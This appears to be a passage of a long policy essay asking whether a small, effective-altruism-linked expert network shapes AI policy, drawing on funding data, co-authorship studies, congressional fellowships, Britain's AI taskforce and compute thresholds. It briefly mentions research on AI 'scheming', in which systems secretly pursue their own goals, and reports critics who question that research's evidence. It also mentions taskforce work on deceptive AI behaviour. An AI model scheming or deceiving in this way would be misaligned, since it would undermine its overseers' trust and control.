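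Comparing this funding with AI companies' spending on policy is difficult because company money goes to lobbyists, in-house policy staff, trade associations, political campaigns and think tanks, and public filings cover only some of these. A foundation that pays for much of the independent safety research could still be a minor influence on AI policy if companies employ many more people to talk to officials. The claim that Coefficient Giving dominates AI policy funding therefore remains unproven. The claim that donors close to effective altruism dominate the funding of independent AI safety work is much more plausible, though it rests on Transformer's judgement rather than an audited total.

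People also move between AI companies, grant-makers, non-profits and government. The founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired people from the grant-makers Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith.

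Examples like these show that the links exist but not how common they are, because a journalist looking for links will write about the organisations that have them. A fair test would be to record the past employers and funders of everyone who advised a government on frontier AI in a given year, then do the same for another subject, such as nuclear safety. The comparison is needed because a good deal of overlap is unavoidable in a field of a few hundred specialists.

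### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is easier to count. In a hypothetical group of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Cara work on AI safety and have all written papers with one another. Dev, Eve and Finn work on AI ethics and have done the same. Cara and Dev have also written a paper together. Of the seven pairs who have co-authored, six (86%) work in the same field.

Network researchers call this tendency to work with similar people homophily. The percentage means little without a baseline. The six researchers could form fifteen pairs, and six of those pairs would be between members of the same camp, so if ties formed at random, about 40% would be within a camp.

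Cara and Dev are also brokers, meaning they connect people who would otherwise have no link. If Ana wants an introduction to Finn, she has to go through both of them. If Cara retires, the two camps lose all contact and homophily rises to 100%.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured homophily and brokerage among AI safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers on other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

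Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

In a network of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 83.1% of ties were between people in the same camp. Among ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and among ties involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the overall same-camp share to 90.7%. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps.

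#### The missing middle

Among authors in the network, who publish repeatedly on these subjects, 51% are mixed, meaning they have used both vocabularies, while 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. This makes it puzzling that 83.1% of ties fall within safety or within ethics, which seems to suggest two closed camps.

The three homophily figures (73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors and 83.1% overall) are consistent if the count excludes ties involving mixed authors. Suppose there are 1,000 ties between safety authors. If these are 73.5% of safety authors' ties, the rest are about 361 ties to ethics authors. The 68.2% rate then implies about 773 ties between ethics authors. In total, 1,773 of the 2,134 ties are within a camp, or 83.1%.

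The calculation has no category for mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain what they did with them. They can't simply have removed the mixed authors, because then there would be no ties between the camps to count. A joint paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms, which is impossible. They probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. If so, the 83.1% comes from dividing a field in two when most of its regular authors are somewhere in between.

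The labelling also produces some homophily by itself. Co-authors' labels are based partly on the papers they share, so they tend to end up in the same camp even if they chose each other for unrelated reasons. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, and found much less homophily. But shuffling also breaks the link between co-authors' labels, so the check can't distinguish a preference for one's own camp from the effect of the labelling.

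The researchers' own checks also weaken the brokerage result. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the paths, because well-connected people lie between almost any two groups. Only about five points of the original 58.0% therefore relate to the split between safety and ethics. When the researchers instead rewired the ties at random, keeping each author's number of ties the same, the figure fell to 38.3%. This suggests that a small core does hold the research network together, but it would do so however one divided the authors.

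Their figures on distance also fit poorly with the idea of two closed camps. Five steps or fewer connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of mixed pairs. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. The safety authors do seem more closely knit.

#### From conferences to policy

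A gap between two communities doesn't show that either one is concentrated. Safety and ethics researchers could avoid each other completely even if both communities were large and diverse.

The sample is a poor guide to policy advice. It contains no law or policy journals and no preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" among their ethics terms, so a paper on licensing frontier models would probably count as ethics or mixed. Their safety terms include robustness and interpretability, which many people study without any connection to effective altruism.

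*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, most of them collected from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from AI capabilities. But both communities worried a good deal about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so people who seldom write together may still bring officials some of the same complaints.

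### Whom international organisations cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, looked more directly at policy by tracing 230,737 scientific papers cited in the policy documents of intergovernmental bodies, such as the UN and the World Bank, between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the papers into 23 subjects, divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and calculated how few authors accounted for 30% of the cited work in each subject.

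In climate modelling, expert influence was concentrated in 258 people, or 0.62% of the cited scientists. In data science and AI, the share was 3.5%, more than five times as large. The 300 leading climate modellers formed one close cluster of co-authors, while the leading 300 in data science and AI had no clear collaborative core.

The concentration claim needs comparisons with other policy fields, and this one counts against it. A few authors still received much of the attention in AI, and in all 23 subjects the leading authors worked together more than chance would predict. But if the standard for concentration is a network of 258 people in climate modelling, AI falls well short of it in these data.

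However, the data may not capture frontier AI policy well. "Data science and AI" is a broad subject that could include papers on predicting crop yields as well as papers on dangerous capabilities. The documents end in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the British summit, so most official work on frontier AI came too late to be included. The data also leaves out national governments.

The most important limitation is that Asatani and colleagues followed only scientific papers, which they acknowledge leaves out informal exchanges and reports published outside journals. Suppose twelve people at three think tanks write every memo on frontier AI that a ministry reads, and each memo cites thirty different academics. Counting the cited academics would make influence look spread across hundreds of people, even though the same twelve people chose them all.

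Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) studied American policy generally in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, using about 2 million documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations, dated from 1998 to 2021. When government documents cited a policy document that drew on science, that document came from a think tank more often than from any other type of organisation. The data predate most frontier AI policy, but if officials learn about AI in the same way, a count of the papers they cite directly misses the main route by which research reaches them.

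#### Does the author's name matter?

Asatani and colleagues also tested whether officials favour well-known scientists, though only for climate research. They paired papers by the 258 influential climate modellers with papers by others on nearly the same topics, published within a year of each other. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap, and note that 97 of the 258 had helped write IPCC reports.

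The true advantage of being well known is probably smaller than the measured one. The 258 were chosen because policy documents cited their work so often, which biased a comparison of policy citations in their favor. The matching accounted for a paper's topic but not its quality. A scientist who helps write an IPCC report can also cite her own papers in it. AI had no equivalent of the IPCC in those years, which may partly explain its looser network.

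### How the AI safety community reproduces itself

These counts don't explain how people come to share beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues studied this in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a qualitative study published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to the abstract that Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, posted for a seminar on the work, they examined four parts of the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

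They argue that these activities reinforce one another. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and finds online forums where people debate the same ideas. She decides on a career reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads safety papers that other members post on the forums. Her moral aim, her career plan and much of her reading have come from the same community.

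Forecasts and prizes could strengthen this cycle. A forecast that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years makes a safety career look urgent, and a prize shows newcomers which questions established members want answered. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community" and argue that it will continue to influence debate about AI because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

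The study gives stronger evidence of how the community holds together than of whether it is unusually closed. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded parallel groups such as the AI ethics community, and many academic fields also have forums, prizes and career ladders. Later writers have sometimes made the findings sound stronger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that identified a risk of "epistemic monoculture", but that warning does not appear in the study's abstract.

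The paper appeared in a special issue on the power of wealthy industrialists over what computer scientists can publish. Several contributors discussed the special issue in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. She worried that readers would mistake their views for an expert consensus. Her estimate is evidence of media prominence, which is easier to see than influence on officials.

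### Is the field insular?

Transformer made the most direct charge of insularity, arguing that AI safety researchers had built their own system for training, funding and publishing, partly because universities were too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers therefore often post their work on the forum LessWrong, where other members can respond within hours.

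This system is fast, but outsiders see less of the work before it spreads. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at conferences. One of their usual answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That is convenient for the researcher, but people likely to object on different grounds may never read the paper.

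One of Transformer's two examples of the possible harm is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called this enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

The other example concerned research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers compared this work to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. They criticized the standards of evidence but took the risk itself seriously.

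In a comment below the Transformer article, one reader replied that most graduates of MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, publish at major conferences, and that a £15 million British government grant programme had attracted about twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations now recruit well beyond effective altruism. These claims were not checked in the article, but the 2,874 pure safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found at peer-reviewed conferences at least show that technical safety research as a whole isn't confined to private forums.

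The community's writing on AI risk has also changed with events. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track how members discussed the subject, and found that their attention moved towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks and did not split into rival camps. These findings don't fully support either side of the argument, since they suggest that the community responds to events but that its members do so together.

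Other policy fields are not very open either. Kim and colleagues found that more than half of the citations between American think tanks stayed within one ideological camp, and that left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. To show that AI safety is especially insular, critics would need to show that it is more closed than other policy fields, but they mostly compare it with an ideal of open science.

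One reader also wrote that the criticism applied much less to research on AI governance. This reply matters more than the others, because officials choosing between a licence and a reporting duty will probably consult governance specialists, not people who study the inside of neural networks. Transformer's examples come almost entirely from technical research. They give reason to worry that errors about AI systems could go unchallenged and reach officials as settled facts, but they are weak evidence about how governance specialists judge policy options.

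### Which kinds of concentration the evidence supports

| Kind of concentration | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Likely for independent AI safety work; unproven for AI policy advice as a whole | Totals for all donors, governments and companies, with policy work counted separately |
| Careers and personal ties | They exist at important organisations; their frequency is unknown | Past employers and funders of everyone who advises a government, compared with another field |
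| Co-authorship | A small core connects much of the technical research; the split into two camps is weaker than 83.1% suggests | The same analysis for policy papers, with mixed authors kept as a group |
| Citation by international bodies | Present, but much weaker than in climate modelling | Data from after 2023 that include think-tank reports and national governments |
| Private advice to officials | Unknown | Meeting records, drafts and interviews |

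The evidence is therefore strongest for technical research and independent non-profits, and weakest for private advice, where a small network could matter most. Critics can reasonably say that a few donors and a few hundred closely connected people make up much of the independent AI safety field. But the studies do not show whether this group also supplies most of the advice governments receive on frontier AI, because they did not count how much comes from companies, officials and other academics.

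## How do experts' assumptions get into government?

An idea can get from a think tank into a senator's bill in four ways. People can bring it with them when they take government jobs, or a government can build an institution around it, adopt a term that already contains it, or accept advice that officials don't have time to check. Counts of authors and grants cannot show this process. For all four routes, there are fairly good records of who had access to officials, but much less evidence that the access changed a decision.

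### People: fellows in Congress and the agencies

American law lets a non-profit pay the salary of someone who works in a congressional office or a federal agency. The office gets a specialist for free and decides what she works on. She may still bring her funder's concerns without anyone telling her to. Suppose a senator asks a new fellow for two pages on the main risks of AI. If the fellow has spent three years studying engineered pandemics, her memo will probably begin with them, while a fellow who had studied discrimination in hiring would write a different memo.

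The best-known case comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that the foundation had in effect created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators in particular for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

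Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that Congress was considering regulating: its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the lack of disclosure. He thought routing the money through Horizon made its origin hard to see.

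Other critics worried that the fellows would crowd out other AI issues. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would lead lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Her concern assumes that Congress would not have time to deal with both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said there was a sense that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then stop paying attention.

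Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. These replies address the suspicion of a profit motive fairly well, but they address the worry about shared assumptions less well, because even a programme that screens nobody will attract people who already share its funder's concerns. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

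Zwetsloot's better argument was that Congress had too few technical staff of its own. He wanted offices to hire permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them, and hoped that fellowships like his would become unnecessary. People outside his network had reached the same view years earlier. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Travis Moore founded the TechCongress fellowship programme because he could not find experts when he needed them as a House staffer. It has since placed 140 people. One of them, Victoria Houed, worked on broadband access and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, so outside-funded fellows can also bring concerns to Congress that have little to do with catastrophe.

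The Horizon fellows' effect on policy is much less clear. Photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. But when Politico asked the offices, Senator Todd Young's spokesman said his fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Even if the fellow was, Blumenthal had other sources for the idea, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023.

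Horizon has grown since then. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place 35 more in 2026, its largest group yet. It had also started a part-time programme that offers mentoring and career grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to work in AI policy. The call for the next fellowship, posted by Binghamton University as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offered senior fellows at least $190,000 and said that over 90% of alumni had gone on to full-time work in policy or government. If that figure is right, the careers probably matter more than the year fellows spend writing memos, because an alumna who becomes a committee's staff director decides whose memos the committee reads.

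The network now extends well into both parties. Horizon's past hosts include the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how the foundation also runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which Horizon launched. These partnerships make it harder to portray Horizon as one party's project, but they have not protected the wider effective altruism movement from political attacks. A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

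Horizon's supporters have not shown that it influences policy either. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed fellows and other people in Washington for its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It reported that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in public service or policy. These results measure access and careers, not influence on policy. An evaluator seeking donations for Horizon would have had good reason to mention a law that a fellow had improved, but such credit is hard to establish, and offices seldom give it publicly.

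### Institutions: Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

A fellow's influence may end when she leaves, but an institution can preserve an assumption for longer, because the assumption affects whom it hires, which equipment it buys and which results it counts as success.

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that described existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) only as "high impact, low probability". That spring the government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The money was originally meant to help Britain adopt safe AI, as a minister later reminded Parliament. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce. In April he had warned in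 the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI".

By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a seven-member advisory board, listed in techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Three members held national security posts: the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two more, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers known for their concern about catastrophic risk. The others were Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the coming summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor. Nobody on the board came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

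The order of work changed too. According to BusinessCloud, the taskforce would start with safety research and only later build up its other two missions, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities. It soon had 11 partner organisations, and Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, listed their fields as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Three of the first four research partners had received money from donors close to effective altruism.

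The taskforce also had a practical reason to hire from such a small circle. It wanted people who could test the most advanced models, and most such people worked for AI companies or safety organisations. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies offered so much more money and prestige. A recruiter with no interest in effective altruism might have hired a fairly similar group.

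The taskforce helped prepare Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers concentrated on the dangers that people would misuse frontier AI, for example to make biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of it. They invited governments, including China's, along with the leading developers and a smaller number of academics and civil society groups. The guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which both work mainly on present harms.

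Many others felt excluded. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, had already complained that the taskforce prioritised industry's voice. The government defended its focus by saying that other international bodies and domestic regulators were already dealing with bias and misinformation, while nobody was dealing with frontier AI. This was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting, but it was less reassuring to people who doubted that work on bias and misinformation would ever get its own summit or £100 million in funding.

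#### What testing could answer

At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to regulate. Its priorities were to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and help governments and others exchange information, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

The case for government testing was strong. The Frontier AI Taskforce had argued that if only the developers tested their models, they would be "marking their own homework". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised access, and government testers could then check some of the companies' claims. For example, they could give a model a hundred computer networks to break into, count its successes, and repeat the test with the next model. Ministers who had depended on the companies' word now had test results, and could consider rules based on the assumption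 that someone could measure dangerous capabilities.

No such test can establish whether three or four companies should control the technology, whether a job centre should use it to decide who gets benefits, or who should pay when it puts people out of work. Those questions need lawyers, economists and elected politicians. They could fade without anyone at the institute dismissing them, because a government that has spent heavily on measuring capabilities will receive regular reports on them for ministers to discuss.

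The founders were not responsible for every gap in the institute's work. Some early tests examined social harm, including whether models gave richer and poorer teenagers different career advice. In February 2025, with a different party in power, ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was the clearest narrowing of its remit, and it was a political decision made more than a year after the experts had set the institute up.

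The original change of direction also has several possible causes. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) says that a meeting between Sunak and the heads of AI companies apparently prompted it. Critics of effective altruism pointed to advisers such as Clifford, who in June had urged an audience at an effective altruism conference to consider joining the government. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, said his colleagues had been petitioning the government for years and were no better at it than before. In his view, the world had simply got worse. ChatGPT had also made AI front-page news, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on something. All of this happened within about six months, so the order of events cannot show which cause mattered most.

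### Words: "frontier AI" as an official category

When "frontier AI" replaced "foundation model" in the taskforce's name, what it was supposed to study also changed. The old term describes how developers build and use a system, while the new one describes how its abilities compare with those of other systems. The official reason for adopting the new term was the risk that the most capable systems might pose to public safety and global security.

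Specialists promoted the term "frontier AI" in the summer of 2023. In July, researchers from several think tanks, universities and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous abilities could severely threaten public safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank which had contributed to the paper, presented it at Downing Street to the prime minister's advisers on AI and senior officials from the technology department. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September, the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it made frontier AI the subject of its November summit.

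For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because this definition is based on capability rather than harm, it includes a leading laboratory's new chatbot that has harmed nobody, but not a ten-year-old statistical program that a town council uses to detect benefit fraud, even if the program wrongly accuses many people.

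The table sets out what follows from three possible starting categories.

| Starting category | Who is in scope | Harms that come to mind | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Testing before release, reporting duties, protection of models against theft |
| Foundation models | Every developer of a broadly adaptable model, including small and older ones | Misuse of copyrighted work, biased training data, dependence on a few suppliers | Disclosure of training data, access for researchers, competition rules |
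| Automated decisions about people | Employers, banks, hospitals, councils and their suppliers | Discrimination, wrongful refusals | Audits of outcomes, rights of appeal, compensation |

The summit definition also covers different models over time. A model that was among the most advanced in November 2023 drops out of the category when better ones appear, even though its abilities haven't changed. If it was dangerous because it could help somebody make a weapon, it is still dangerous, and by then many more people may have a copy. A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem but covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper.

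Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2024 that people should stop using the term "frontier AI", mainly because of its metaphor. A frontier suggests empty land that belongs to whoever gets there first, and settlers used that picture to justify taking land where other people lived. She argued that applying the metaphor to AI makes a few companies look like explorers and hides the people whose work and data they use. Her criticism of the metaphor is persuasive, but she did not test whether officials would have chosen different policies under a plainer name, and the metaphor seems unlikely to have had much effect by itself. The scope of the definition matters more, and it would be the same whatever the government had called these systems.

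Officials who disliked the term "frontier AI" could still frame the risks differently. During the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a London speech that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him. The summit's own declaration mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. The EU's AI Act avoids the term and refers instead to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but its rules for those models apply to many of the same companies, and it regulates high-risk uses separately. A government can therefore use several categories at once if it has the staff and the political will to write rules for each.

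The new name may also have merely recorded a decision already made. By September 2023 Hogarth was in charge, his board was in place and the summit's subject was set. The presentation at Downing Street is good evidence that experts brought the concept to people with power, but showing that it changed their minds would require drafts from before and after the meeting.

### Deference: who has time to check?

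Most officials who work on AI also work on many other issues. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 no member of the House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI, and that Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such person. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff often came to him with the same problem: "my boss wants to do something on AI. That's all the direction I've gotten".

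A legislative staffer with four days to produce a bill will welcome a finished proposal. If an expert sends her one with definitions, a threshold and a list of duties, she can spend the four days improving it and tell her boss that a specialist wrote it. To find out whether a very different approach would work better, she would have to start again without help. Accepting a draft that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, is a sensible use of her time, but it favours whoever sends one first. In April 2023 a RAND researcher wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, according to Politico.

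From 1972 until the 1990s, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports for congressional committees under a board of legislators from both parties. The office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, when Congress abolished it. A team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over some of the work and now has more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no replacement. Companies and outside groups fill much of the gap with briefings. Kosar thought privately funded fellowships were broadly useful, but asked why Congress relied on the private sector for expertise it could hire.

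Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, argued that American officials, besides being short of staff, give technologists too much authority, even over questions outside their field. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Some legislators wanted to give experts even more authority. The sponsor of a New Jersey bill to create a state AI officer said it was better to let people with deep experience frame the policy than to have legislators try to prescribe it.

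Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress asked to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of data and computing power for researchers and students. Congress required all 12 members to be technical experts, although the Biden administration later added an economist and a policy specialist in supporting roles. The 104-page final report described in detail how to build and run the resource. Only two paragraphs dealt with the problem it was supposed to solve, that people outside the big companies could not afford enough computing power. Mittelsteadt called this an economic question and cited market research suggesting that the cost of computing seldom keeps new firms out.

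The example is good but not conclusive, because Congress had asked for a plan to build something. The members therefore had a reason to write mostly about how to build it, and economists with the same instructions might have done the same. Mittelsteadt did not call the proposal a bad idea. His count also puts company executives and professors in one group, although they often want different things. Deference to technologists may well keep economists and lawyers out of policy discussions, but it doesn't determine which technologists' views prevail. Raji and Venkatasubramanian, for example, are also computer scientists, and they disagree strongly with the researchers who worry most about extinction.

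#### Inside the ministries

People who advise ministries privately have described how deference works from the adviser's point of view. One French advocate, who moved from technical safety research into policy about two years ago, says roughly 70% of his organisation's work is private memos and letters to a single policymaker. He concentrates on ministers' personal staff because he thinks two or three people there matter more to French AI policy than the whole parliament.

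At first, he came to meetings with urgent warnings and prepared talking points. He now prefers to find out what an adviser is working on that month and help with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. When a question closer to his own concerns comes up, she rings him. In his notes, he often tells her that she can support a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. He is then going beyond technical advice to judge what is politically feasible, and she may have no easy way to check either that judgement or the proposal itself.

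He recognizes that this approach is dangerous because an adviser who never says anything unwelcome becomes a sycophant. Another person who works in French AI policy pointed out that outsiders can't correct private advice. A rival can attack a mistake in a published paper, but nobody outside the office sees a bad memo. Hardly anyone can measure the memo's effect, either. The advocate counts how often official documents cite his recommendations, but a fellow campaigner objects that this mostly rewards language officials already found acceptable. Sebenius raised the same difficulty about treaties.

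His most specific claim concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which companies answer a published set of questions about how they manage risk. He says his group got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. Anyone with the successive drafts could check when those questions appeared and who proposed them, which can't be done for most of the cases above. However, these are only questions in a voluntary questionnaire. He also partly credits the group with larger successes, but his colleague still doubts it had much to do with them, and the advocate himself says he doesn't really know.

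## How did particular options travel from expert papers into law?

Specialists' papers did much to shape compute thresholds, frontier safety frameworks and export controls on AI chips, all of which governments have written into official texts. Licensing had many of the same backers but failed. Dated papers, testimony and laws make it fairly easy to see who proposed what and when. Whether officials would have adopted the same measures without the specialists depends on who else wanted them, and why.

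### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the number of simple calculations used to train a model, which engineers estimate at about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is a rule of thumb. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two calculations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the software works out how to correct the model.

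Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), which is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of President Biden's threshold of 10²⁶.

Researchers were interested in computing power long before any government set a limit. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, described how chips could record evidence of large training runs for inspectors to check. The same month Matheny (2023), the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took a related idea to the Senate.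 In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he asked senators to consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but he suggested no threshold.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) said that a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ operations as possibly dangerous. The figure was one of several options in an appendix, and the authors said they had no definite recommendation. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations, and OpenAI posted the paper on its website.

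#### From testimony to the American order

On 19 September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had previously worked on technology policy at the White House, brought the same number to Congress. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he proposed security rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times more than anyone had used before. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the hearing had three witnesses. One came from RAND, which Matheny was running, and another from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he had founded.

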